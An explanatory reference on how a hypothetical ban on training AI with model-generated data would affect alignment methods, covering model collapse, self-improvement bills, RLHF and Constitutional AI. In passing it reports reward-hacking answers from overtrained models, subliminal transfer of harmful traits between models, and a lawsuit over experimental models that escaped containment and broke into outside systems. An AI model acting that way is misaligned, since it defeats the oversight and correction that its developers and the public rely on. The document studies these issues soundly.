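# How a Ban on Synthetic Training Data Would Affect AI Alignment Methods

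## How models are trained and where model-generated data enters

Synthetic data is data that an algorithm or model has produced, rather than data recorded from people or the world. If an AI model produced it, it is also called model-generated data, a narrower term that covers labels, scores and probabilities as well as text. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text, and a good deal of that text now comes from other language models. Examples include worked solutions to maths problems, rewritten web pages, sample conversations and judgments about which of two answers is better.

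Most of the methods that developers use to make models safer also depend on synthetic data, so a law against training on it would affect those methods too. How much it would affect them depends on the law's wording, which is difficult to judge without some idea of how training works.

### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the model's output comes closer to what the developer wants. Training happens in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

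Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model processes trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It gets most of its knowledge and general command of language this way. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the process for six open models, down to single documents. One document in the pretraining data is an ordinary web page with a few questions added at the end. One of the questions is how often the letter "g" occurs in the page, and it is followed by the answer, 28 times.

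Supervised fine-tuning uses far less data. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to produce the answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one such set of 200,000 conversations. Half are synthetic dialogues on varied subjects. A quarter deal with software. In these, the prompt contains a GitHub issue (a bug report or request on the code-sharing site) and some of the surrounding code, and the answer lists the files to change, proposes the fix or supplies a test that reproduces the problem. The model learns only from the answers.

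In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying an example answer. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model learns from text it has just written. Each training item consists of a task and a way of scoring it, such as a question to research with a search engine and a program that checks the result. The K2 Team trained its largest model this way in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning.

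A pretrained model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment training aims to make the model act as its developers or users intend and avoid harm. Most of it happens in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it can start earlier. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave and why, and uses it at several stages of training. Claude generates much of the data for this training: documents that help a model learn the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses.

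### What a model can contribute

That list from Anthropic already mixes different kinds of contribution, and a ban could treat them differently.

Model-generated data most obviously enters training as text. The K2 Team had two existing open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions to about 250 million maths problems with all the reasoning included, which produced about 1.2 trillion tokens. The team did not check these solutions against the right answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that a few bad steps among them do little harm.

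A model can also label or rank existing text without changing it. For example, Claude ranked possible responses, and the K2 Team's classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) attached topic labels to billions of web pages.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each attempt. This often comes from a reward model, which developers have trained to score answers. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA released the reward model it had used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. The model in training need not receive any text from the reward model, whose scores affect it only through changes to its weights.

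Finally, developers can use a model to select which human data to keep. The K2 Team ran three classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and sorted the documents into 20 grades, using the highest grade any classifier gave each one. Roughly 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens ended up in the top tier. The classifiers wrote none of this text, but selection on that scale greatly affects the model trained on it. Developers also use classifiers to screen for safety. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists model-based classifiers among the tools that may keep illegal material out of the training data.

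### Why developers use it, and how much

People usually give scale, cost and consistency as the reasons for moving from human-written to model-written material. Scale is the easiest to show. The K2 Team trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. People writing 1,000 words an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need nearly four million working years to match that. Fine-tuning requires far less writing. At half an hour each, 200,000 conversations would take about 50 working years, which is expensive but well within a large company's means. Human authors therefore can't replace models for pretraining, but for much of alignment training the obstacle is closer to an ordinary budget problem.

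A model can apply the same written principles to a million answers, whereas human raters disagree with each other and with themselves. But text written by a model also tends to be repetitive. When the K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B invent programming tasks, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, and the team had to remove these endings. To make the tasks more varied, the team changed the topic, difficulty, style and other features of each request, with about 66 billion possible combinations.

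Developers' own reports put more weight on the need for material that people seldom write down. The web has plenty of finished proofs but few records of someone working towards one, trying a step and abandoning it. The K2 Team generated reasoning of this kind to fill the gap and to shift the balance of subjects. OpenAI likewise describes using specialised models where data for a domain, language, task or format is scarce.

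*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also provides some direct evidence that synthetic data works. In its test, models trained on mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text all had higher average benchmark scores than a model trained on plain web text. Each run used 21 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what K2-Horizon's mid-sized models were trained on, and the benchmarks measured ability, not safety. The result gives developers a reason to want synthetic data in general, but it is little evidence about whether alignment training needs it.

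The K2 Team's figures on how much synthetic data developers use are among the clearest. Its 10 trillion synthetic tokens make up about 45% of the 22 trillion on which four of its six models trained. That share depends on what counts as synthetic. In the trial mixture from which the team derived its final one, synthetic reasoning, behaviour and instruction data add up to about 45%, and web text is a separate category. But the web category includes public datasets in which about three quarters of the tokens are rephrasings, translations and question-and-answer pairs that a model made from web pages. If the 10 trillion leaves these out, as the matching percentages suggest, the full share is probably above half.

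Rewritten web pages also made up most of the synthetic data for the Trinity models from the US company Arcee. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a textbook. The largest Trinity model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, but Arcee does not say how many were synthetic.

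The leading commercial developers disclose much less. The European Union requires a public summary of training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources it must cover. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra confirms that the company generated text, images, video and audio with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and various specialised models, and lists safety as one possible use. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in total but does not give the synthetic share. California also has a disclosure law, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both responded with general categories, including synthetic data, but had named no specific datasets. These disclosures confirm that both companies train on model-generated data but do not show how much.

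### A test clause

No government appears to have banned training on model-generated data. English-language searches in December 2026, which returned mostly US material, found no law or bill that bans synthetic training data by name. US lawmakers have proposed related restrictions. One Senate bill would restrict training on personal data and copyrighted works (Barnes & Thornburg, *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works*, 2025). A draft House bill could lead to sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models by querying them (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligent AI, which it defines by a system's capabilities, not its training data.

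For want of a real ban to examine, this reference uses a hypothetical one, written for the purpose:

> No person may train an AI model on data generated in whole or in part by an AI model.

The sentence covers a method only if every element applies, so it helps to examine each element separately.

"Train" covers any adjustment of a model's weights. This includes every stage described above, as well as training a reward model or a web-page classifier, which are also AI models. Testing a model is not training it, but in practice the two are linked because developers look at where a model failed and then make training data to fix it. The K2 Team describes using its evaluations to inform later data and training.

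The word "data" clearly covers text, but it may or may not cover a score. In reinforcement learning the score determines which way the weights move, and how far, so a regulator could reasonably call it data that the model trained on. A developer might answer that the model trains on its attempts and that the score is just part of the procedure, but this would be a poor defence because an AI model wrote the attempts. Taken literally, the clause forbids reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers, even if a human supplies every score. Anyone drafting such a ban probably wouldn't intend that.

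The word "generated" in the clause appears to let developers use a model to select training data. A classifier that grades a web page generates the grade but not the page, so if only the page goes into training, the natural reading is that the clause does not apply. But if the classifier learned to grade from examples that another model had graded, training the classifier was itself a breach.

The broadest phrase in the clause is "in whole or in part". It plainly covers a web page that a model has rephrased, where a person supplied the facts and the model supplied the sentences. The clause is much less clear about how small a part is enough, and whether it has to be part of a sentence, a document or the whole dataset. OpenAI's web crawl for GPT-6 Astra ran until about May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, so it is bound to contain pages that people wrote with a chatbot's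 help or that a chatbot wrote alone, mostly unlabeled. If one such page is enough to bring a dataset under the ban, ordinary pretraining on the current web would be illegal, even for a developer that never set out to generate data.

The phrase "by an AI model", by contrast, narrows the test clause, since it leaves out ordinary software. More than 80% of the K2 Team's maths problems came from fixed procedures, such as templates with numbers filled in. They are synthetic by the usual definition, but the clause does not cover them if no AI model made them. Nor does it cover the question about the letter "g", which a simple program can answer by counting. Other questions in the same set are about the most frequent verbs in a page, and the team found the verbs with a component of spaCy, a language-processing toolkit, that is itself a small trained model. The K2 Team describes all of these answers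 as computed by a program and not generated by a model, but anyone applying the test clause would have to decide whether that is true.

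## The arguments for a ban and the bills that come closest

No legislature has debated the test clause, so the case for it has to come from researchers, companies and campaigners who have raised separate worries about model-generated data. They argue that repeated training on it makes models worse, that it speeds up AI's improvement of AI, passes hidden traits from one model to the next, lets companies copy their rivals, and disguises the use of personal or copyrighted material. Any of these harms might justify some restriction, but they justify restricting data by its origin only if the origin causes the harm. In most cases, the main cause is something else.

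### Model collapse

The best-known argument for a ban is that training on synthetic data makes models worse. A model's output is an imperfect sample of what the model learned, so a second model trained on that output inherits the first one's errors and adds its own. As model-written text spreads across the web, later models will train on more of it, so models will deteriorate from one generation to the next unless developers train them on human data. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse.

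A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is about the smallest model that shows the effect. Two numbers describe it: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance, which measures its spread. Suppose someone draws M random samples from the curve, fits a new curve to them, throws the old curve away and repeats the process. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The variance it chooses is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this figure comes out too low, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M. Over many rounds the shortfalls multiply:

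> expected variance after n rounds = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × original variance

With 100 samples per round, the curve loses an average of 1% of its variance each time, and after 200 rounds an average of about 13% remains. A few runs that keep much more variance pull that average up, and in the median run less than 2% remains. The centre also drifts because each new mean is slightly off, and after 200 rounds it is typically almost one original standard deviation from where it started. The curve is then narrow and in the wrong place, so it hardly ever produces the values that were once rare.

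By the same formula, collapse is slow when each round has many samples. With a million samples per round, the variance falls by only about 0.02% over 200 rounds. Language models generate far more text than that, so common patterns are fairly safe. A fact that appears in only a handful of documents is still at risk because its effective sample is only those few documents.

This calculation doesn't depend on an AI model, because the damage comes from replacing a source with a finite sample of itself. If someone replaces 100 documents written by people with 100 drawn at random from them, allowing repeats, and does the same with each new set, the expected variance in the documents' lengths shrinks by the same factor each round.

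Experiments on language models fit this account. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. But when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

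Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took up that point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, which examines what happens if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the error after 200 rounds is 200 times what it was after one. If the data accumulate, the new batch in round n is only one nth of the pool, so its random error shifts the fitted model by only one nth as much. The squared errors then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. That sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.65 times its first value however many rounds follow. The team found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories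 and in models that generate images and molecules.

Accumulating data enlarges the training set every round, so each round takes more compute. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2025) tested a way to limit this by keeping all the data in the pool but training each generation on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance declined slowly rather than collapsing. That is less reassuring than a firm bound on the decline, but much milder than the collapse in which a model's output degenerated into lists of jackrabbits.

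*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, gives the collapse argument more support. It studies a single round of training on a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follows a slightly wrong rule. Even when the synthetic share is small, adding more of the same mixture eventually stops helping, because the model learns the wrong rule along with the right one. Keeping the human data does not remove this problem. But human answers with a consistent mistake would limit the model in the same way, so the cause is again the error in the data rather than its synthetic origin.

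The kind of synthetic text also matters. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models trained on one part rephrased web text and two parts ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster, and rephrased text caused no visible decline at foreseeable scales. Mixtures that included textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch did show patterns that collapse theory predicts. The rephrasing result is consistent with the 2026 tests described above, in which mixtures with up to 90% synthetic text beat plain web text, and with the strong models that the K2 Team built on data that was about half synthetic. None of this work tested a long chain of model generations, where the theory predicts the worst damage.

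France's Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique, which advises the culture ministry on copyright, has nonetheless relied on the collapse claim in a report. The claim is useful to rights holders because, if models decay without fresh human writing, developers would have to keep buying it from authors. The research supports a weaker version of the claim, that developers need to keep human data and check what they add to it.

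Developers already have a strong reason to do both, since a collapsed model is a bad product. But they can't fix the web alone. When one company's chatbot fills it with unlabelled text, every other company's next crawl gets worse, while the first company is barely affected. That is a respectable case for regulation, specifically for labelling output when a model produces it. A ban on training would leave the same text on the web, and nobody could comply without the same labels.

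### Self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. The argument for a ban begins with the premise that AI already does a growing share of AI research. On this view, better models do more of this work and speed up progress, until it moves faster than people can test the new systems or keep control of them. Each model contributes to the next partly by generating training data, so cutting off that data would slow the loop.

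Good evidence supports the early premises. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. But that use includes writing code, running experiments and analysing results as well as producing data, so an AI agent can speed up the loop without writing any training examples, for instance by finding a more efficient training algorithm.

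Conversely, much training on model output is not recursive in any worrying sense. Bounded self-refinement differs from open-ended self-improvement. In bounded refinement, a model improves its answers against a fixed standard, such as written principles or a checker that people built. In open-ended improvement, the system also gets better at the process of improving, for example by designing stronger training methods for its successor.

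A law based only on who wrote the training data can't distinguish a model whose gains shrink with each round of refinement from one whose gains make the next round's gains larger, since both could be training on text they wrote themselves. As a toy example, suppose a model starts with an ability of 40. If each round closes half the gap to a ceiling of 80, the model moves to 60, 70 and 75. If each round instead adds half of the model's current ability, it moves to 60, 90 and 135.

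However, a ceiling can be very high. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go entirely from games against itself and became stronger than the best earlier programs. It could learn from its own play alone because the rules of each game reliably determine who has won. AlphaZero was a bounded case, since it never designed a successor or learned anything outside board games, but the test clause would have prohibited it. Mathematics and programming have similarly reliable checks, and reinforcement learning in these fields can take a language model well past the human examples it started from.

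The test clause would slow AI development considerably by stopping most current training methods, including those used for alignment. Read literally, it bans reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, which is behind much of the recent progress in reasoning. It would still let AI write the code and run the experiments for AI research, so a rule on automated research would address the danger more directly.

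### Hidden traits, copied models and laundered data

A third worry is that a model's output carries traces of its tendencies that readers can't detect. Text from a teacher model with a harmful tendency may get through every filter and still transmit that tendency to a student model trained on it, as experiments on "subliminal learning" have shown for some related pairs of models. A developer could then spread a fault through a family of models without noticing.

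The data's origin matters more here than it does for collapse. The same sentence can be harmless from one source and risky from another, so inspecting the sentence isn't enough. The risk depends on which model produced the data and whether that model has a fault, but a blanket ban would treat a carefully tested teacher model and a compromised one alike. It would also stop developers from using model-generated data to pass on traits deliberately, which is much of its purpose in alignment training.

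Companies that sell access to models object on commercial grounds. Building a leading model costs a great deal, but a rival can send it millions of questions, train on the answers and acquire much of its ability for far less. The rival might also drop the original's safeguards. If this becomes routine, companies have less reason to invest, and governments find it harder to keep advanced AI from hostile states. The harm here comes from copying without permission, so it doesn't arise when a company trains a small model on the output of its own larger one, or when a developer uses models whose makers have published them, as the K2 Team did. The draft House bill on Chinese and Russian copying covers only unauthorized copying and does not restrict ordinary synthetic data.

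The last argument for a ban is that it would stop companies from using synthetic data to launder protected material. If a company trains a model on novels or medical records without permission, the model can write new stories or patient histories that stay close to the originals. A second company that trains on those can truthfully say that it never copied the novels or records, and the authors and patients have no way to trace what happened.

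This could happen, but the harm depends on what the first model learned and how much of it appears in the output. Worked solutions to arithmetic problems, for example, don't reveal anyone's medical history. Synthetic medical records can protect patients if they preserve the general pattern of a disease without reproducing any individual's record. A ban could also make the original problem worse, because developers who lost their synthetic data would want more human data to replace it. Lawmakers can restrict the use of personal data more directly. For example, one of the bills that California legislators introduced in December 2026 would ban the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

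### The federal bills

Of these worries, only self-improvement has produced ambitious legislation. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules in place. Their summary defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that equals human thinking across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Individuals who try to evade the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison.

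The bill comes closest to training data in its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen reports in Reason that the definition covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill names six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and another is hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

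Whether this would cover model-generated data depends on what counts as automating research. Producing training data is part of AI development, and a model that writes 250 million maths solutions has automated a task that no human workforce could finish. On that reading, the model that wrote the K2 Team's solutions has the first trait. A narrower reading would require a system to run the research process by choosing experiments and acting on the results, so writing solutions on request would not be enough. The word "automate" fits either reading, and the bill does little to clarify it, since it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

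Even on the broad reading, the trait belongs to a system, not a dataset, so the bill would outlaw the model that generates the data. It would not obviously outlaw training on text that the model had already produced, or on the output of a weaker model without the trait. The test clause, by contrast, leaves every model legal but prohibits training on model output.

The trait of modifying one's own functions raises a similar question for alignment training. When Claude writes documents about its constitution and Anthropic trains Claude on them, Claude's output helps change its behavior. But people at Anthropic decide to run the training, so it is natural to say that they modify the model with its help. If a future system wrote the data, started the training run and installed the result, the bill would apply much more clearly.

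The general pause would probably affect alignment research more than any of the listed traits, because it would halt development of advanced models whatever data they used. The new department would then review developers' plans in advance and approve systems before public release, so it could write rules on synthetic data itself.

Supporters say the alternative is to trust companies that admit they may lose control. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders build more advanced products if they acknowledge this risk, and he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar argued that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk, and said the bill would not pause all AI. As Roll Call reports them, the sponsors' arguments are about capability and control and do not depend on what models train on.

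Schlangen objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill outlaws models that people already use. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection to punishing potential harm is weaker than the concern about what the bill covers. Laws on explosives also restrict what a thing could do, and waiting for harm makes little sense if the feared harm is irreversible. But a criminal law needs a boundary that people can identify, and "could lead to" sets no minimum probability.

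Some people who share the sponsors' fears also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but called for a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that others oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill partly addresses this objection by making such agreements a goal of US policy, but the pause would not depend on one.

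Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might attract Republican votes and would be easier to pass. It may be harder to write, because the scope of the whole law would depend on how it defines recursive self-improvement. The larger bill doesn't define the term, but that gap affects only one provision.

Rep. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is more targeted. It would ban recursive self-improvement and models that, "on their own", alter their core objectives, the measures that contain them or the controls that shut them down. Developers could resume such work once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, takes these details from CNBC's account of a summary that Khanna provided, so the bill's final wording may differ.

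The phrase about core objectives is directly relevant to alignment training, which is meant to shape a model's objectives. A model that revises its answers by written principles and then learns from the revisions helps change its own objectives. The words "on their own" would probably exclude this method as long as developers choose the principles and start the training. As people delegate more of that work to AI, the exclusion would cover less, and the developer would have to ask the agency for approval. It seems sensible for a regulator to focus on how much people still control, which can't be determined just from the fact that a model wrote some of the text.

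Khanna's bill would also create an agency to license the training and deployment of frontier models, the most advanced ones, and place independent auditors inside the leading companies. Khanna told CNBC that there is "a civilizational extinction risk". He consulted safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than AI executives. This makes the bill somewhat independent of the industry, but companies know best how their training works, and a definition of self-improvement drafted without them could easily miss common practices or cover them unintentionally.

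### The California bills

California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December 2026 with several bills on the same subject. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act from Sen. Josh Becker, comes closer to regulating model-generated data than any bill in Congress. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Developers would also publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide computing power between safety and new capabilities.

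Accounts differ on how automatic the limits would be. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes them as powers the emergency office could use after certain findings about the pace of progress. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bills' text, lists the limits on computing power, minimum safety spending and the delay as provisions of the bill, with outright speed limits as a further possibility.

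The waiting period is the provision most likely to affect synthetic data. On any ordinary reading, a developer that has a new model write lessons for another model is using the new model for training. SB 27 would delay this use but not prohibit it, and in the meantime the developer could generate the data with an older model. OpenAI, for example, used several earlier models to make training data for GPT-6 Astra, and the waiting period would not have affected that work if it had already expired for those models.

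The provision is harder to apply to other methods. A model that learns from its own attempts is training itself, so a rule about training "others" might not cover it, even though this is the most direct case of a model learning from model output. Developers also often build a new reward model to score the next model's answers. If the reward model is large enough to count as a frontier model, they might have to leave it unused during the waiting period. The rule could then delay part of a model's safety training while its reinforcement learning on mathematics, which a simple checker can score, continued.

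The limit on computing power also relies on categories that are hard to separate. Training on preference data can make a model both more helpful and less willing to assist with a crime in the same run, so someone has to decide how much of that run is safety work. Because the limit is a percentage, a company that may use 20% of its chips for self-improvement can also double that work by doubling its chips. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon has reservations about using fractional limits for this purpose but supports other provisions.

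Becker argues for the bill on the grounds that the "race dynamic" prevents companies from slowing down even when they are afraid of what they are building. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies skip basic safety practices because none can risk falling behind. If that is right, a limit on all the leading developers could help even those it restrains. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports the bill partly because of a lawsuit Bonta's office brought against OpenAI over experimental models that escaped the company's control and broke into outside systems. That case is good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence for limiting how models train one another, since the complaint concerns how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests.

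Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but expects "some very good objections to its key provisions". The endorsement depends on Mowshowitz's belief that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz says that a year earlier, the danger of clumsy or excessive enforcement would have been reason enough to oppose such a bill. Someone who expects slower progress could accept the rest of the reasoning and still reject the bill.

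SB 11 would go further. Mowshowitz calls it an outright moratorium, and it appears to be the bill from Sen. Jerry McNerney that Focal News describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) likewise reports a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The bill's effect on training data would depend on how it defines self-improvement. News coverage of the California package describes self-improvement both as AI that improves itself without human intervention and as AI systems that build more capable successors. The second definition might well cover Claude writing part of the training data for a stronger Claude under the direction of Anthropic's staff, but the first would not.

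Another bill, AB 1 from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, avoids much of this difficulty because it would not prohibit recursive self-improvement. It would treat it as a catastrophic risk under the state's existing AI transparency law and place evaluators inside the companies that develop frontier models. An imprecise definition would do less damage in this bill than in a moratorium, because a developer whose case was unclear would have to explain its use of model-generated data to an evaluator but could keep training.

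## Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, and Constitutional AI

As explained earlier, the test clause read literally forbids reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because RLHF trains a model on its own answers. This holds even if people supply every score, which a lawmaker who wanted to keep AI out of AI training might not expect. The methods that grew out of RLHF breach the clause in more places.

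### What RLHF optimises

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful or the less harmful answer. Developers typically collect at least tens of thousands of these choices.

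Nobody can judge every answer in a long training run by hand, so the developer trains a reward model to predict what people would choose. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted preference:

> probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

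The language model then trains against the reward model, with this objective:

> maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. Both averages are taken over answers sampled from the model in training. The first rewards high scores. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

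The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to maximize its scores will learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues saw this in models they had trained for too long. Some became overly harsh, and others answered harmful prompts with "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

To illustrate how the two terms trade off, suppose the starting model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The best trade-off multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The helpful answer's share rises from 10% to 45% when β is 0.5, and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero whatever its score. RLHF changes how often a model gives answers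 it could already produce, so the model has to generate those answers during training.

### Learning from its own answers

The averages cover every possible answer, which is far too many to calculate, so the developer estimates them from samples. The model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this, each answer then changes the weights as follows:

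> change in weights ∝ (score − baseline) × gradient of log π(y|x)

The gradient is the direction that makes answer y more likely. The baseline is roughly the score the model normally gets on that prompt, so training makes better-than-usual answers more likely and worse ones less likely. The drift penalty can be subtracted from the score.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient, except that the bracket always equals 1. Fine-tuning on an answer that a person wrote adjusts the weights to make that text more likely. Reinforcement learning does the same when it rewards an answer that the model wrote, by an amount that depends on the score. It is therefore hard to argue that the sampled answers are only a by-product, since the developer has to feed them back through the model, token by token, to compute the update.

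RLHF therefore falls under the clause even when the judges are human. Training the reward model is another breach, because it learns from pairs of model-written answers, although people chose between them.

A drafter could fix part of this problem by letting a model train on its own answers. That exemption would allow the last stage of RLHF, but it would require a test for when two models count as the same one, because the reward model is usually separate from the language model and normally learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote.

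### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any answer as harmful. Instead, people wrote a set of short principles, called a constitution, and a model applied them, using 16 to revise answers and 16 to compare them. The team said it chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes.

The process starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it helps too readily with harmful requests. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an invented app. The model then receives a prewritten instruction to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes a critique saying that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After a second instruction, it rewrites the answer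 to advise against the idea.

The team repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, using a randomly drawn principle each time. It then discarded the drafts and critiques, paired each revised answer with its original prompt, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the prompt, and a feedback model receives them as a multiple-choice question along with one of the principles. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model doesn't have to write anything, because the probabilities it gives to options A and B, perhaps 80% and 20%, are used as the label. A reward model learns from these labels, and the rest of the process is the same as in RLHF.

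The table follows the wifi prompt through both stages and applies the test clause to each item.

| Item | Who wrote it | How the test clause applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt about the neighbour's wifi | A crowdworker | Not covered, unless the conversation includes earlier model replies ("in part") |
| Draft answer | Helpful-only model | "Generated by an AI model", but nobody trains on it |
| Instructions to criticise and revise | Anthropic's researchers | Not covered |
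| Critique | Helpful-only model | "Generated by an AI model", but nobody trains on it |
| Revised answer | Helpful-only model | Every element met: a model trains on it |
| Two new answers to compare | Fine-tuned model | Every element met: the reward model trains on them |
| Label, such as 80% to 20% | Feedback model | Every element met, if "data" includes labels |
| Answer sampled during reinforcement learning | Model in training | Every element met |
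| Score for that answer | Reward model | "Generated by an AI model", but it may not be "data" |

The first row is less secure than it looks, because models wrote some of the prompt text. The paper's prompts are partial conversations, so when a crowdworker spends several turns baiting a model, the prompt includes the model's replies. A model also wrote most of the harmful prompts outright. The team had 42,496 from people and had a pretrained model write another 140,335 after showing it a few examples.

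The first stage produced four revised answers for each of these prompts, about 731,000 in total. To keep the new model useful, the team added two answers from the helpful-only model for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts that people had written. The fine-tuning set therefore held about a million answers, all written by a model. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. For reinforcement learning, the team added 965,442 more model-written prompts, which brought the model-written share of all prompts to about 86%.

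Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation, making 10,274 judgments of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback. These models were also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier ones often gave stock refusals.

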